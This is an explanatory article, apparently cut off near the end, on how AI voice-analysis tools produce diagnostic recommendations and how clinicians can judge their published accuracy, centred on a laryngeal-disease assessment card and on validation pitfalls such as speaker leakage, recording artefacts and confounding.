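# How clinicians can check diagnostic recommendations from AI voice analysis, and what trust in them requires

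## How software turns a voice recording into a diagnostic recommendation

Voice tools are programs that analyse a recording of someone's voice or speech and return a diagnosis, a risk score or an alert. According to *Using voice and speech data in healthcare* (Malo, Bouhouita-Guermech and colleagues, 2026), the idea is decades old, but recent machine learning has made large-scale use conceivable.

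Suppose a teacher comes to a voice clinic after six weeks of hoarseness. In a quiet room, he holds an "ah", then an "ee", and reads one sentence aloud into a microphone. Before anyone has looked at his larynx, the software shows the otolaryngologist (an ear, nose and throat specialist) a suggested category, "benign vocal fold lesions", along with ratings of how rough and breathy his voice sounds and a few lines explaining the suggestion.

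The teacher is invented, but *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real screen of this kind, an "assessment card" built at Beijing Tongren Hospital and tested with 32 clinicians. Guidelines call for laryngoscopy, a direct look at the vocal folds, once hoarseness has lasted four weeks or whenever the doctor suspects a serious cause. The card is meant for use before that examination, not instead of it, while the clinician is still guessing at the cause and deciding whether the patient should be examined sooner because of a possible cancer.

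### How illness changes a voice

Speech begins when air from the lungs pushes the closed vocal folds apart. As the air rushes through, the pressure between the folds drops, and this drop, together with the folds' own springiness, closes them again. *The Human Voice as a Digital Health Solution Leveraging Artificial Intelligence* (Muddaloor, Baraskar and colleagues, 2025) describes how this repeated cycle breaks the airflow into pulses. In a man's speaking voice, the cycle repeats about 120 times a second. The throat, mouth and nose filter the resulting buzz, strengthening some frequencies and damping others. The speaker turns the same buzz into "ah" or "ee" by moving the tongue, lips and jaw. The brain plans the words and coordinates about 100 muscles to produce them.

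Illness can interfere at any of these points. If the vocal folds do not close fully, air leaks through turbulently and the voice sounds breathy. If they press together too hard against high pressure from below, it sounds strained. Uneven tension between the two folds makes them vibrate irregularly. *Overview of Automatic Speech Analysis and Technologies for Neurodegenerative Disorders* (Sheikh, Sahidullah and Kodrasi, 2025) explains that poor coordination of the tongue and lips slurs speech, disturbed rhythm or intonation flattens it, and damage to language itself causes trouble finding words or building sentences. Such language problems are typical of Alzheimer's disease. In Parkinson's disease, the folds often close weakly or incompletely, and speech becomes monotonous, less clear and more often interrupted, according to *Analysis of Voice, Speech, and Language Biomarkers of Parkinson’s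 Disease*.

Different illnesses can make a voice sound the same, which makes diagnosis difficult. A paralysed vocal fold and a small growth can both keep the folds from meeting, and either can make the voice breathy. A voice tool has to infer which illness is causing the sound, and a better microphone will not remove all of the ambiguity.

Laryngeal disease is only one of the uses under study in 2026. Mental health is the most common subject in the literature that Malo and colleagues reviewed, with depression, stress and suicidal thoughts among the targets; they also mention diabetes and autism. *Longitudinal Evaluation of Dysarthria Progression in Patients with Parkinson’s Disease* describes the aim of detecting Parkinson's early and tracking its progress. *Research Advances in Diagnostic Methods for Prevalent Neurological Diseases* covers work on amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which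 destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. Researchers hope to detect changes in speech movement that standard clinical assessments of ALS miss. Dementia tools check for hesitation and a simpler vocabulary. Landon (2026), in *How AI can help with early schizophrenia diagnosis*, reports on attempts to detect schizophrenia from speech. Muddaloor and colleagues list heart failure, coronary artery disease and asthma. When they wrote, in May 2025, neither the US Food and Drug Administration nor the European Medicines Agency had approved any vocal biomarker.

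### The task and the microphone

What a recording can reveal depends first on what the patient does. A sustained vowel isolates the vocal folds and the breath. Muddaloor and colleagues prefer it because it works in any language and accent and speaking rate hardly affect it. However, it contains no words and almost no articulation, so it cannot show a word-finding problem. The patient has to read aloud for the software to assess articulation and timing, and speak freely, for example by describing a picture, for it to assess word choice. The software analyses a transcript of the free speech for features such as vocabulary diversity and how common the chosen words are, two of the measures in *Listening to the Mind*.

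Recording conditions need as much care as the speaking task. Rong and Heidrick (2026), in *An interpretable, clinically grounded framework for digital speech biomarker development*, asked people with ALS, people with Parkinson's disease and healthy volunteers to read a standard 330-word passage. Each wore a head-mounted microphone about 5 cm from the corner of the mouth, the recording level stayed fixed throughout the session, and the participants with Parkinson's disease read while their medication was working. Differences in distance, level or medication could each have altered the measurements without any change in the disease. Hou and colleagues recorded patients and healthy controls in the same room with the same equipment, so a model could not tell the groups apart by differences in the room or microphone. Home recordings lack these controls, and Muddaloor and colleagues report that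 models detect voice abnormalities less accurately in them.

### Four kinds of input, from readable to opaque

A digital recording is a series of numbers, tens of thousands for each second of sound. Some models process these numbers directly, but most use a more compact representation. The choice of representation largely determines how much a clinician can later inspect.

Acoustic measures are the most readable. Each is a number with a defined formula, and jitter is the usual example. One opening and closing of the vocal folds is one period, and jitter expresses how unevenly the periods follow one another. In Praat's *Voice 2. Jitter*, a manual page for a widely used speech analysis program, local jitter is the mean absolute difference between successive periods divided by the mean period. Say that four successive periods of the teacher's "ah" last 8.0, 8.2, 7.9 and 8.1 milliseconds. Four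 periods give three differences (the textbook formula in Aalto University's *jitter and shimmer* divides by N − 1 for this reason):

- mean difference: (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.233 ms
- mean period: (8.0 + 8.2 + 7.9 + 8.1) / 4 = 8.05 ms
- jitter: 0.233 / 8.05 = 0.029, or about 2.9%

In practice the calculation runs over a long vowel. Three seconds at this pitch contain some 370 periods.

The teacher's jitter of 2.9% is far above 1.040%, the threshold for pathology in the Multi-Dimensional Voice Program (MDVP), another common analysis program. But he would not stand out among the people whose recordings were used to develop and test the Beijing model. Their median jitter was 1.87%, and a quarter of them had values above roughly 3.2%. The figure therefore supports the impression of an irregular voice but does little to explain the irregularity.

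The jitter value also depends on which program computes it. Praat's *Voice 5. Comparison with other programs* describes an artificial vowel with perfectly regular periods and 1% added noise. Praat measures its jitter as 0.02%, while MDVP measures it as 0.6%. Praat finds each period by matching the shape of the whole wave, which averages out most of the noise. MDVP measures from one highest peak to the next, and noise shifts the peaks. For the same reason, the 1.040% threshold is probably too high, according to Praat's documentation. A clinician checking a tool's jitter value therefore needs to know which method produced it.

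Other acoustic measures are just as concrete. Shimmer is like jitter, but measures variation in the strength of successive cycles. The noise-to-harmonics ratio compares noise with the regular part of the sound, and maximum phonation time is how long the patient can hold a vowel. Anyone with the recording could measure pauses and articulation rate by hand. Rong and Heidrick counted any silence of at least 150 milliseconds as a pause, and calculated articulation rate as words per unit of time, excluding pauses.

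Even inputs defined by formulas can be too numerous for a person to read. openSMILE, a popular program for extracting such features, can produce 6,552 numbers from one recording, according to Sheikh and colleagues. Rong and Heidrick instead grouped 50 features into six composite markers and compared those markers with standard tests of cognition and intelligibility.

A spectrogram is a picture of sound, with time along the bottom, frequency up the side, and energy shown by colour or brightness. Speech-language pathologists train to read spectrograms, and can see pauses and formants, the bands where the mouth and throat resonate. But *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a systematic review by Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues (2026), points out that linking a region of a spectrogram to something audible, such as a tremor on one syllable, is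 much harder than spotting a visible tumour on an X-ray. A clinician may see where the energy lies and still not know what is wrong with the sound.

Cepstral coefficients compress the picture further. The software cuts the recording into short frames, computes the spectrum of each on a scale that mimics human hearing, takes logarithms, and then transforms the spectrum again as if it were itself a signal. It keeps perhaps a dozen or two numbers per frame. These separate the buzz of the vocal folds from the filtering of the vocal tract and give a smoothed description of the tract's shape, which makes them useful for detecting poor articulation. They are bad for explaining it, because the seventh coefficient does not correspond to anything a clinician can hear or see. (Not everything cepstral is obscure. Cepstral peak prominence, a single number that reflects how clearly periodic a voice is,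 served Rong and Heidrick as their measure of voice quality.)

Embeddings are the least readable way to represent a recording. Each one is a long list of numbers produced by a neural network. Networks such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learn to produce these numbers from large amounts of unlabelled speech, roughly by filling in stretches hidden during training. No one wrote a formula for the numbers, and no position in the list has a fixed clinical meaning. Sheikh and colleagues describe embeddings as the state of the art for detecting disordered speech. Ebraheem and colleagues also credit them with substantial gains in performance but rank them hardest to interpret, and they see a trade-off between performance and interpretability. The evidence that embeddings are hard to interpret is firmer than the evidence that they improve performance, since much of the performance evidence comes from small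 datasets.

### From the model to the card

The model is the part of the software that turns these inputs into an answer. Developers run it on recordings from patients with known diagnoses and adjust its internal settings until its answers match those diagnoses reasonably well. Then they stop adjusting the settings and test the model on recordings from other patients. If the input is just a few acoustic measures, a simple statistical classifier is enough. Developers usually feed spectrograms to the kind of network also used for photographs, and embeddings to a small final layer that converts them into one score per disease.

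A classifier of this sort can only output a category on its list. The Beijing list has seven: healthy, benign vocal fold lesions, functional dysphonia (a voice disorder without a visible structural cause), immobility of one vocal fold, sulcus vocalis (a groove in the fold), precancerous or malignant lesions, and spasmodic dysphonia (involuntary spasms of the larynx). If the teacher's hoarseness had another cause, the card would still show one of these seven.

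Hou and colleagues used an audio language model, which is like the large language models behind chatbots but accepts sound as well as text. They started with Qwen3-Omni, an existing model with published weights, and trained it further on recordings from 1,556 people at their clinic and other speech data. The model receives the recording, the acoustic measures and patient information, including demographic details, occupation and voice use. Its suggestion about the teacher may therefore be based partly on his occupation.

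The model writes a diagnostic category, a set of ratings on the GRBAS scale, and a rationale. Trained listeners use the GRBAS scale to score a voice from 0 to 3 for grade (overall severity), roughness, breathiness, asthenia (weakness) and strain, and the model estimates the scores such a listener would give. The rationale reads like a colleague's note. In one training example, it cites mild roughness, raised shimmer and noise, and years of heavy voice use at work, and concludes that a benign lesion fits better than a functional disorder. The developers wrote these examples knowing the correct diagnosis, so the model learned to produce reasons that fit a category. Those may not be the reasons it chose the category, and Hou and colleagues did not check whether they were.

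To get from text to a recommendation, the software takes a vote among the model's readings. The model processes each of the three recordings alone, each pair joined end to end, and all three joined together, which makes seven readings. The category with the most votes goes on the card, and a random draw settles ties. If the teacher's readings are four for benign lesions, two for precancerous or malignant lesions, and one for functional dysphonia, the card shows "benign vocal fold lesions" and the vote count. All seven readings reuse the same three recordings, so their agreement measures how steady the model's answer is for this patient, not how often such answers are right. Four votes out of seven therefore does not mean a 57% probability that the recommendation is correct.

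The same votes can also produce different advice. The Beijing software has a separate malignancy alert, which goes off when at least two-sevenths of the readings favour precancerous or malignant lesions. The teacher has two such votes, just enough to set off the alert even though his card would suggest a benign lesion. The clinicians in the study saw only the card. The two results can differ because the card reports the most common answer, while the alert is meant to avoid missing a dangerous lesion.

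Nothing in acoustics dictates two-sevenths. The developers chose it on a group of 195 people whom they had set aside for tuning, as the highest threshold that still caught at least 80% of the precancerous and malignant lesions. At that setting the alert went off for 31 of the 36 people who had such a lesion. That share, 86.1%, is its sensitivity: the proportion of people with the disease whom the tool flags. It stayed silent for 125 of the other 159, and that share, 78.6%, is its specificity: the proportion of people without the disease whom the tool leaves alone. A lower threshold would catch more lesions at the price of more false alarms. Where to stop is a judgement about which error is worse, and whoever sets the threshold makes that judgement for every clinician who later uses the tool. (How likely cancer is once the alert has gone off is another quantity, the predictive value, and it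 depends on how common cancer is among the patients.)

### Right in general, and right about this patient

Measuring a model's accuracy requires a reference standard, which is the best available test or judgement of what each patient had. In the Beijing study, an otolaryngologist made the diagnosis after examining the vocal folds under stroboscopic light. Tissue analysis confirmed every precancerous or malignant lesion, and three senior colleagues who had not seen the model's output resolved the inconsistent cases. The doctors did not use acoustic analysis. If they had used jitter to reach the diagnosis, a model that also receives jitter could have appeared more accurate than it was, because the same measurement would have shaped both its output and the reference standard. The reference standard is less certain for some conditions, such as depression, which no biopsy can confirm and which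 is usually assessed by interview or questionnaire.

Tool validation compares a tool's results with a reference standard across a group of patients. It measures how well the tool performs in a stated population, such as a sensitivity of 86.1% among people assessed at one voice clinic in Beijing. It does not establish whether the suggestion about the teacher is correct. That requires a case check, in which a clinician tries to establish whether one recommendation for one patient is right.

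Checking a recommendation and trusting the tool that produced it require different evidence, and neither kind can replace the other. A doctor seeing a hoarse teacher can replay his recording to judge whether the voice is rough, and she can measure the jitter again. She will soon examine his vocal folds, which will come close to settling the diagnosis. But she can't tell from an embedding that it indicates a benign lesion, or work out from one patient how often the tool misses cancers, so she relies on studies for both. How much she relies on them depends on what the tool is used for. If it sorts hoarse patients before laryngoscopy, the examination will soon test its recommendation. Nobody can check a prediction of dementia years ahead on the day it is made, so trust in that prediction depends almost entirely on the tool's validation.

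Trust is a willingness to believe that the tool's advice is sound, while reliance is acting on that advice, as when a doctor changes her provisional diagnosis because of the card or brings the laryngoscopy forward because of the alert. The two often go together, but a doctor with a full waiting room may follow advice she doubts, and one who thinks highly of a tool may overrule it because of something she heard in the voice herself. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording decisions. Hou and colleagues had each clinician choose a category without the card, then keep or change that choice after seeing the card one to two weeks later. A clinic should want appropriate reliance, which means accepting the tool's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A doctor who always accepts the advice or always rejects it falls short of this, however much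 she says she trusts the tool.

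## How to judge a voice tool's published accuracy

Hou and colleagues tested the Beijing model on 195 people whose recordings they had kept out of training and tuning. On its own, the model chose the right category for 140 of them (72%). They then ran the unchanged model on another 195 people, whom the clinic had assessed between April and August 2026, and it was right for 67%. A program that always chose the most common category, "benign vocal fold lesions", would have been right for 31% of the first group.

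The malignancy alert flagged 30 of the 35 precancerous or malignant lesions in the held-out test (sensitivity 85.7%) and 33 of 38 in the later group (86.8%). Its specificity was 79.4% in the held-out test and 87.9% in the later group. These sensitivities are rough estimates because there were so few lesions. The 95% confidence interval for the first (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from 73% to 97%.

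Each of these figures depends on who was studied, how they were recorded and what standard they were judged against, so a doctor needs to know how the study produced a figure before applying it to her own patients. Voice research includes examples of nearly everything that can go wrong.

### Who were the patients, and who were the controls?

The most impressive result in the Beijing study is also the least useful. In the held-out test, the model distinguished the 175 patients from the 20 healthy controls without error.

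The controls were people about to have surgery for benign thyroid disease, with no voice complaint and normal-looking larynxes. The patients had all come to the clinic because they were hoarse, so asking people about their voices could have separated the two groups. Screening is harder because it means finding the few people with a serious lesion among many who are hoarse from a cold or from shouting, or finding early disease in people who think their voice is fine. The study included neither population, and Hou and colleagues say that the perfect separation is not an estimate of screening performance. Without the controls, the model was right for 120 of 175 people, or 69%, which is the better guide to how it does with hoarse patients.

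Studies often test voice tools on easy comparisons. Marrero-Gonzalez, Diemer and colleagues (2024), in *Application of artificial intelligence in laryngeal lesions*, pooled two voice studies and obtained a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 82%. Both studies only distinguished normal voices from pathological ones, so these figures don't measure how well the tools detect cancer.

The exclusions matter as much as the controls. Hou and colleagues excluded patients with more than one voice disorder, patients with previous vocal fold surgery, and anyone whose diagnosis was not one of the study's six diseases. Voice clinics see all of these patients, and many are probably harder to classify than those the study included.

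### Did the same speakers appear in the training and test data?

Most voice datasets contain several recordings of each person. Suppose a researcher has six per person and randomly puts 70% of all the recordings into training and 30% into testing. On average, fewer than 1 in 400 test recordings will come from a speaker who isn't in the training data, because that speaker's other five recordings would all have to be in the test set too (0.3 to the fifth power is about 0.0024). Because models are very good at recognising individual voices, this overlap can cause leakage, where a model scores well by matching a test voice to a person whose diagnosis was in the training data, without having learned much about the disease.

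A small University of Oxford collection has about six recordings of a sustained "ah" from each of some 30 people, roughly three-quarters of them with Parkinson's disease. Published accuracies on it rose from 91.4% to 100%. In 2017 *Detecting Parkinson's disease from sustained phonation and speech signals* raised the suspicion that the researchers behind such figures had put recordings of the same person in both training and test sets, which may have inflated the accuracies. The collection remained popular. A 2025 review, *Applications of machine learning for computer-aided diagnosis of Parkinson's disease*, found it in 28 of 47 articles on voice, and noted that the same speech samples often appeared in both training and test sets.

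*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) measures the effect for Parkinson's voice data using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool gives 1. With recordings shuffled freely, the AUC was 0.892. Keeping each speaker's recordings together, with no other change, lowered it to 0.693. A drop of that size would turn a promising tool into a poor one, but its exact size is uncertain because some test sets contained only one or two healthy people, and the confidence interval for the average drop just includes zero.

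Readers often can't tell whether a study tested its tool on people whose voices were also in the training data. *Voice disorders classification using machine learning*, a scoping review of 80 articles, found that most did not clearly describe how they separated training and test data. Only three explicitly used different speakers in each. *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues, 2026) excluded 32 evaluations because fragments of one person's speech could appear in both the training and test data.

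At a minimum, the training and test recordings must come from different speakers. Information about the test patients still leaks into the tool if researchers include them when choosing the most useful acoustic measures or setting the alert threshold. *Continuous-Speech Parkinson's Disease Detection Using Acoustic and Inharmonicity Features* (2026) describes a good way to prevent this. The researchers did the feature selection, scaling, tuning and threshold-setting without the test speakers, then applied the results to them unchanged. The Beijing study passes both checks because its developers kept each person's recordings in one set and fixed the alert threshold before the held-out test.

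### Did the recordings of the sick and the well differ in some other way?

Keeping the training and test speakers separate does not help if the sick and the well were recorded in different conditions. The best-known case is the Pitt corpus, which was the largest public database for detecting Alzheimer's from speech. In its recordings, people with and without the disease describe a drawing of a kitchen scene. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, removed all the speech and trained a model on the remaining silences. It identified the people with Alzheimer's with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 97.2% when the full recordings were used.

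The pauses themselves probably did not reveal the disease. People with Alzheimer's do hesitate more, but Liu and colleagues had joined the silences together and did not use the length of each one. They also trained a model on the participants' speech and tested it on the voices of the interviewers, who did not have the disease. It still classified the participants correctly 83.1% of the time. When they removed steady background noise and evened out the volume, accuracy fell to 63.1% on the silences and 82% on the full recordings. On silences from a Mandarin dataset, the same method did little better than guessing. Liu and colleagues concluded that background noise and other features of the recording environment had differed between the two groups.

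Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language. Researchers use the name for models that get the right answer from the wrong cue. Hundreds of papers have cited the Pitt corpus, a set of speech recordings used in dementia research. Any accuracy figure based on its unprocessed sound is now suspect, because the model may have relied on such a cue.

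That was 2024. In September 2026 Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, ran a similar test on five other widely used speech datasets, with no speaker in both the training and the test data. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. These are their results with wav2vec 2.0 embeddings on unprocessed sound:

| Dataset | What the model had to identify | Full recording | Silence only |
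|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | depression | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| TORGO | dysarthria (slurred or weak speech from poor muscle control) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS | where the recording took place | 0.85 | 0.89 |

In the depression dataset, the model did no better with the speech added than with the gaps between speech alone. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so there was no diagnosis to predict, and the model identified the recording site instead. In a study that recruits its patients at a hospital and its controls somewhere else, a model could tell the two groups apart by recording site.

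In MDVR-KCL, though, the silences were almost useless, so the model must have been using speech. TORGO has only 15 speakers, which leaves about three for testing, so a difference of 0.03 between scores means little. A "silence" may also contain an audible breath, which could carry real information about illness. Jouaiti and Ma do not claim that all the published performance comes from artefacts, and they did not identify the cues. But when they tried the obvious remedy of setting all the TORGO recordings to the same loudness, a model using only the silences still scored 0.92.

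Researchers are advised to routinely test models on silences or very short excerpts. A department considering a voice tool can ask the vendor for the same test, which would be worth running on the Beijing model too. Its patients and controls were recorded in the same room with the same equipment, which removes the most obvious recording difference between the groups. But the recordings used to develop and test the model date from October 2004 to March 2026, and some were made with head-mounted microphones and others with table-top ones. If one disease was more common in certain years or with one type of microphone, the model could have used those recording differences to identify it.

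### Could symptoms, age or sex explain the result?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups tried to detect the infection from coughs, breathing and speech. By July 2022, 93 published papers had reported that this could work, 44 of them with performance figures above 0.90. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on a far larger scale in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, as part of the UK government's pandemic response. They collected recordings from 67,842 people with laboratory test results, 23,514 of whom were infected. At first their best model also looked good, with an AUC of 0.846.

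The problem was how people were recruited. Most volunteers from the national testing programme had taken a test because they had symptoms. Those who tested negative came largely through other routes, and many of them felt well. Infection and symptoms were therefore much more strongly correlated among the volunteers than in the population (0.66, against 0.15 under random recruitment). A model that could detect only that someone was ill would have appeared to detect COVID-19.

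To remove this effect, Coppock and colleagues matched infected and uninfected people on age, gender and reported symptoms, so that the model couldn't use these to infer who was infected. The AUC dropped to 0.619. Training a new model on matched data raised it only slightly, to 0.635.

They also tested whether the audio was more accurate than a questionnaire. In a test group built to resemble the general population, a model given only symptoms and demographic details scored 0.757, the audio model scored 0.733, and the two combined scored 0.787. The recordings added a little, but not enough to make the combined model consistently more useful in practice. On another research group's dataset, the symptoms model scored 0.81 and the audio model 0.68.

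The same worry applies to newer work on other diseases. *Continuous-Speech Parkinson's Disease Detection Using Acoustic and Inharmonicity Features* warns that age and sex may confound its results, since both change the voice. The worry also applies to the Beijing study, because some of the patient information its model receives, such as demographic details, probably predicts cancer without any sound. In the 18 studies of laryngeal lesions that Marrero-Gonzalez and colleagues pooled, 92% of the patients were men.

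Nobody knows how much of the 72% comes from the voice. Hou and colleagues tried removing parts of the input from an earlier version of the model. Its F1 score fell by 0.03 without the patient information and by 0.02 without acoustic measures such as jitter. But every version kept the recording, and a model can infer the speaker's sex and approximate age from a recording alone. They never tested a model with the patient information and acoustic measures but no recording, which they list among the study's limitations. The same comparison badly damaged the case for the COVID-19 classifiers. If the information on an intake form worked nearly as well, a clinic would have little reason to buy a voice tool.

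### What counted as the right answer?

With its laryngeal examinations and tissue analysis, the Beijing study had a strong reference standard. Depression tools rarely have anything comparable.

The largest recent example is Kintsugi Voice. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025) reports on 14,898 adults in the United States and Canada who each answered the question "How was your day?" into their own device for at least 25 seconds. The developers trained the model on 10,442 of them and tested it on the other 4,456. Sensitivity was 71.3% and specificity 73.5%.

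The study appeared in the *Annals of Family Medicine* and proposes the tool for primary care, but it recruited participants through social media advertisements rather than at a practice, and paid them $5. Three of the five authors worked for the company that makes the tool and held equity in the company.

The reference standard was the PHQ-9, a nine-item symptom questionnaire that participants filled in themselves. A score of 10 or more counted as moderate to severe depression. The tool's sensitivity of 71.3% therefore means that it flagged 71.3% of the people who scored 10 or more, which may differ from the share of people with depression it would detect. Mazur and colleagues put the questionnaire's sensitivity and specificity at 88%. Measured against a clinical interview, the voice tool could perform worse than reported if it has learned to reproduce the questionnaire's errors, or somewhat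 better if some of its apparent errors were the questionnaire's.

A tool that imitates a questionnaire could be useful because, by some estimates, doctors screen for depression in fewer than 4% of primary care visits, and speaking for half a minute takes patients little effort. It is less useful where patients can simply fill in the PHQ-9.

The headline sensitivity and specificity also exclude 920 participants, about a fifth of the test group, for whom the tool returned "Further Evaluation Recommended". If those results were spread evenly across participants, the tool flagged only about 57% of everyone who scored 10 or more. Sensitivity was also lower in men (59.3%) than in women (74.0%), and men made up only 27% of the training group. A practice that relied on the overall figure would miss more depressed men than it expected.

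Muntean-Codrea and colleagues reviewed voice tools for depression and anxiety, accepting only studies in which a clinician had made or administered the assessment. That ruled out several popular datasets, including DAIC-WOZ, and left 34 studies containing 37 evaluations, all but one of which concerned depression. The median AUC, where studies reported one, was 0.861, which looks better than the Kintsugi result. But the median evaluation had just 118 participants, and small studies are more likely to be published when their results are unusually good.

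### Has anyone tested it somewhere else?

A held-out test uses people from the same source as the training data. A test on later patients is a little harder for the model, because equipment, staff and the mix of diseases can change. External validation goes further by testing the model on people from another place, recorded and diagnosed by different staff.

The Beijing model has been through only the first two stages. The fall in accuracy from 72% to 67% may be chance, since the confidence intervals (65% to 78%, and 61% to 74%) overlap heavily. The model did much worse on some of the rarer categories in the later group. It recognised 4 of 12 people with sulcus vocalis and 2 of 6 with spasmodic dysphonia, which it had recognised in 6 of 7 people in the held-out test. These numbers are too small to support a conclusion either way. *Data-driven refinements for voice disorder classification*,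 another study of voice disorders, dropped any category with fewer than 10 test patients for this reason. No one knows how the model would perform in another hospital, in another language, or with patients who see a general practitioner first.

Most published evaluations of voice tools lack external validation. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues found external validation in 12 of the 37 evaluations they reviewed. Nine of those used a second existing dataset, and only three tested a fixed model on a new, independent group of patients recruited for the purpose. Three of the 37 evaluations took place in a working clinical or community setting. When one group tested its model across languages, performance fell substantially. *Voice-Based Detection of Parkinson’s Disease Using Machine and Deep Learning Approaches* covers 69 studies, fewer than 15% of which had any external or cross-dataset validation.

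Muntean-Codrea and colleagues also graded the evaluations for clinical readiness, rating 24% low, 65% moderate and 11% high. The moderate grade is generous, because twelve evaluations received it only for having at least 100 participants, with no test outside their own dataset or in real use. No evaluation met all five of the review's criteria: sample size, external validation, prospective data collection, a real-world setting and some form of explanation.

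### How likely is an alert to be right?

Even if a tool's sensitivity and specificity are accurate, a doctor who sees an alert still needs to know the tool's positive predictive value, which is the share of its alerts that are correct. This share changes with the setting in which the tool is used.

In the held-out test, 17.9% of people had a precancerous or malignant lesion. A specialist voice centre can have a proportion that high. In a general practice it would be far lower, so take 2% as an illustration. With a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 79.4%, 1,000 people in each setting would produce these results:

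| | 17.9% have a lesion | 2% have a lesion |
|---|---|---|
| People with a lesion | 179 | 20 |
| Lesions flagged | 153 | 17 |
| Lesions missed | 26 | 3 |
| False alarms | 169 | 202 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 153 / 322 = 48% | 17 / 219 = 8% |

The tool has the same error rates in both settings, but about one alert in two is right at the voice centre, compared with about one in twelve in the general practice.

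Whether one in twelve is acceptable depends on what follows an alert. Coppock and colleagues used a formula for this in their COVID-19 study, and a simplified version works here. If B is the benefit of flagging a real lesion and C is the cost of a false alarm, the net benefit per person tested is:

prevalence × sensitivity × B − (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) × C

At 17.9% prevalence, the tool's benefit outweighs its harm as long as finding a lesion is worth slightly more than one false alarm. At 2%, finding a lesion has to be worth about twelve false alarms. Twelve may be acceptable for catching a cancer sooner if a false alarm means an earlier laryngoscopy for someone who needed one anyway. They seem harder to justify if false alarms send hundreds of people with passing colds to a clinic that is already full.

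Negative results need the same care. In the held-out test, 96.2% of the people the alert did not flag had no precancerous or malignant lesion, but that figure is high partly because 82.1% of the whole group had none. Across the two test groups, the alert missed 10 of 73 lesions, or about one in seven. Hou and colleagues conclude that it cannot be used to rule out malignancy or delay laryngoscopy.

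A tool's published predictive value can depend heavily on who was recruited for the study. Mazur and colleagues report that 69.3% of the depression tool's positive results were right, but just over 45% of their participants had a high questionnaire score. If only 8.6% of the people tested were depressed, the figure they cite for major depressive episodes in the US population, about 20% of positive results would be right.

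These recalculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the patients change. Mazur and colleagues call them generally stable, but Coppock and colleagues say that both depend on who takes the test. Their own data support this: infected people were harder to pick out when more of the uninfected people had symptoms. In a general practice, cancers might be at an earlier stage and harder to hear, and more of the other patients might have rough voices from infections. The 8% is therefore a rough guide, and the true figure could well be lower.

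### Is the score a probability?

Many voice tools display a score between 0 and 1, or a percentage. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of disease only if the tool is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of patients who score around 0.8 have the disease. To check this, researchers group patients by score and compare each group's average score with the share who had the disease.

A good AUC doesn't show that a tool is well calibrated, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer halved every score from a well-calibrated tool, the AUC would stay the same, but the probabilities would all be too low. Calibration can also fail when a tool is used in a new setting. A model whose scores were accurate in a clinic where 18% of patients had a lesion will usually give scores that are too high in a clinic where only 2% do.

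Kintsugi Voice's score is easy to misread as a probability. Its developers scaled the model's output to run from 0 to 1 and describe higher values as greater confidence. The tool reports signs of depression above 0.5631, reports none below 0.4449, and recommends further evaluation in between. The developers chose these cut-offs to keep both false positives and false negatives low. The reported results don't show that a score of 0.6 corresponds to a 60% chance of depression, and the same score would mean a lower chance in a population where depression is less common than it was in the study. The vote count on the Beijing card isn't a calibrated probability either.

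### How common are these faults?

Ebraheem and colleagues systematically assessed 25 studies of clinical voice and speech models using PROBAST+AI, a checklist for judging studies of prediction models. It covers the participants, the model's inputs, the outcome and the analysis. Two reviewers rated each study independently. They judged the risk of bias in the model's evaluation to be high in 23 studies, low in one and unclear in one. They found data leakage in six studies. Test sets were often small and unlikely to be representative, and hardly any study had checked calibration.

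The review's sample is not typical of all voice tools, because it covered only deep learning models with some method of explanation, in studies published by February 2025. The checklist is also strict, because a study that rates poorly in one area is rated at high risk of bias overall. That rating means the study's accuracy figure could be misleading, but it does not show that the figure is wrong, or by how much.

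The checklist can also miss problems. Ebraheem and colleagues rated the inputs as low risk in the evaluation of all 25 models. Yet their review includes the Pitt corpus, TORGO and DAIC-WOZ, three of the datasets in which a model could do as well from silence as from speech. A reviewer who has only the published paper can't hear a background hum in the patients' recordings. To detect it, the reviewer would need access to the recordings, or the developer would need to run the model on the silences and publish the results.

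## What a clinician can confirm by listening and by examination

A doctor who receives a recommendation can gather more evidence about it than someone reading the published study. She can play the recording, question the patient, examine the larynx or order blood tests. Questioning the patient and listening to the recording are the simplest of these checks, but specialists do surprisingly badly with them.

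### What specialists can tell before they look

In *Diagnostic accuracy of history, laryngoscopy, and stroboscopy*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2013) asked six laryngologists (specialists in the larynx) to diagnose hoarse patients from case descriptions. A diagnosis counted as correct if it matched what surgeons had found when they looked directly at the larynx. The laryngologists were correct in 5% of cases with only the history and physical examination, and in 68.3% with images of the larynx. The result was the same whether the images came from ordinary laryngoscopy or from stroboscopy, which uses a flashing light to show the vocal folds vibrating in slow motion.

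For cancer, the abstract gives 33% from history and examination and 100% after imaging. The 33% is doubtful, because the same abstract says the laryngologists suspected cancer in 10 of 60 assessments, were right once and missed it five times, which would be one in six, or 17%. Since there were six laryngologists, six assessments of a patient with cancer suggest that only one patient had it. On either figure, most of the laryngologists missed the cancer until they saw the larynx.

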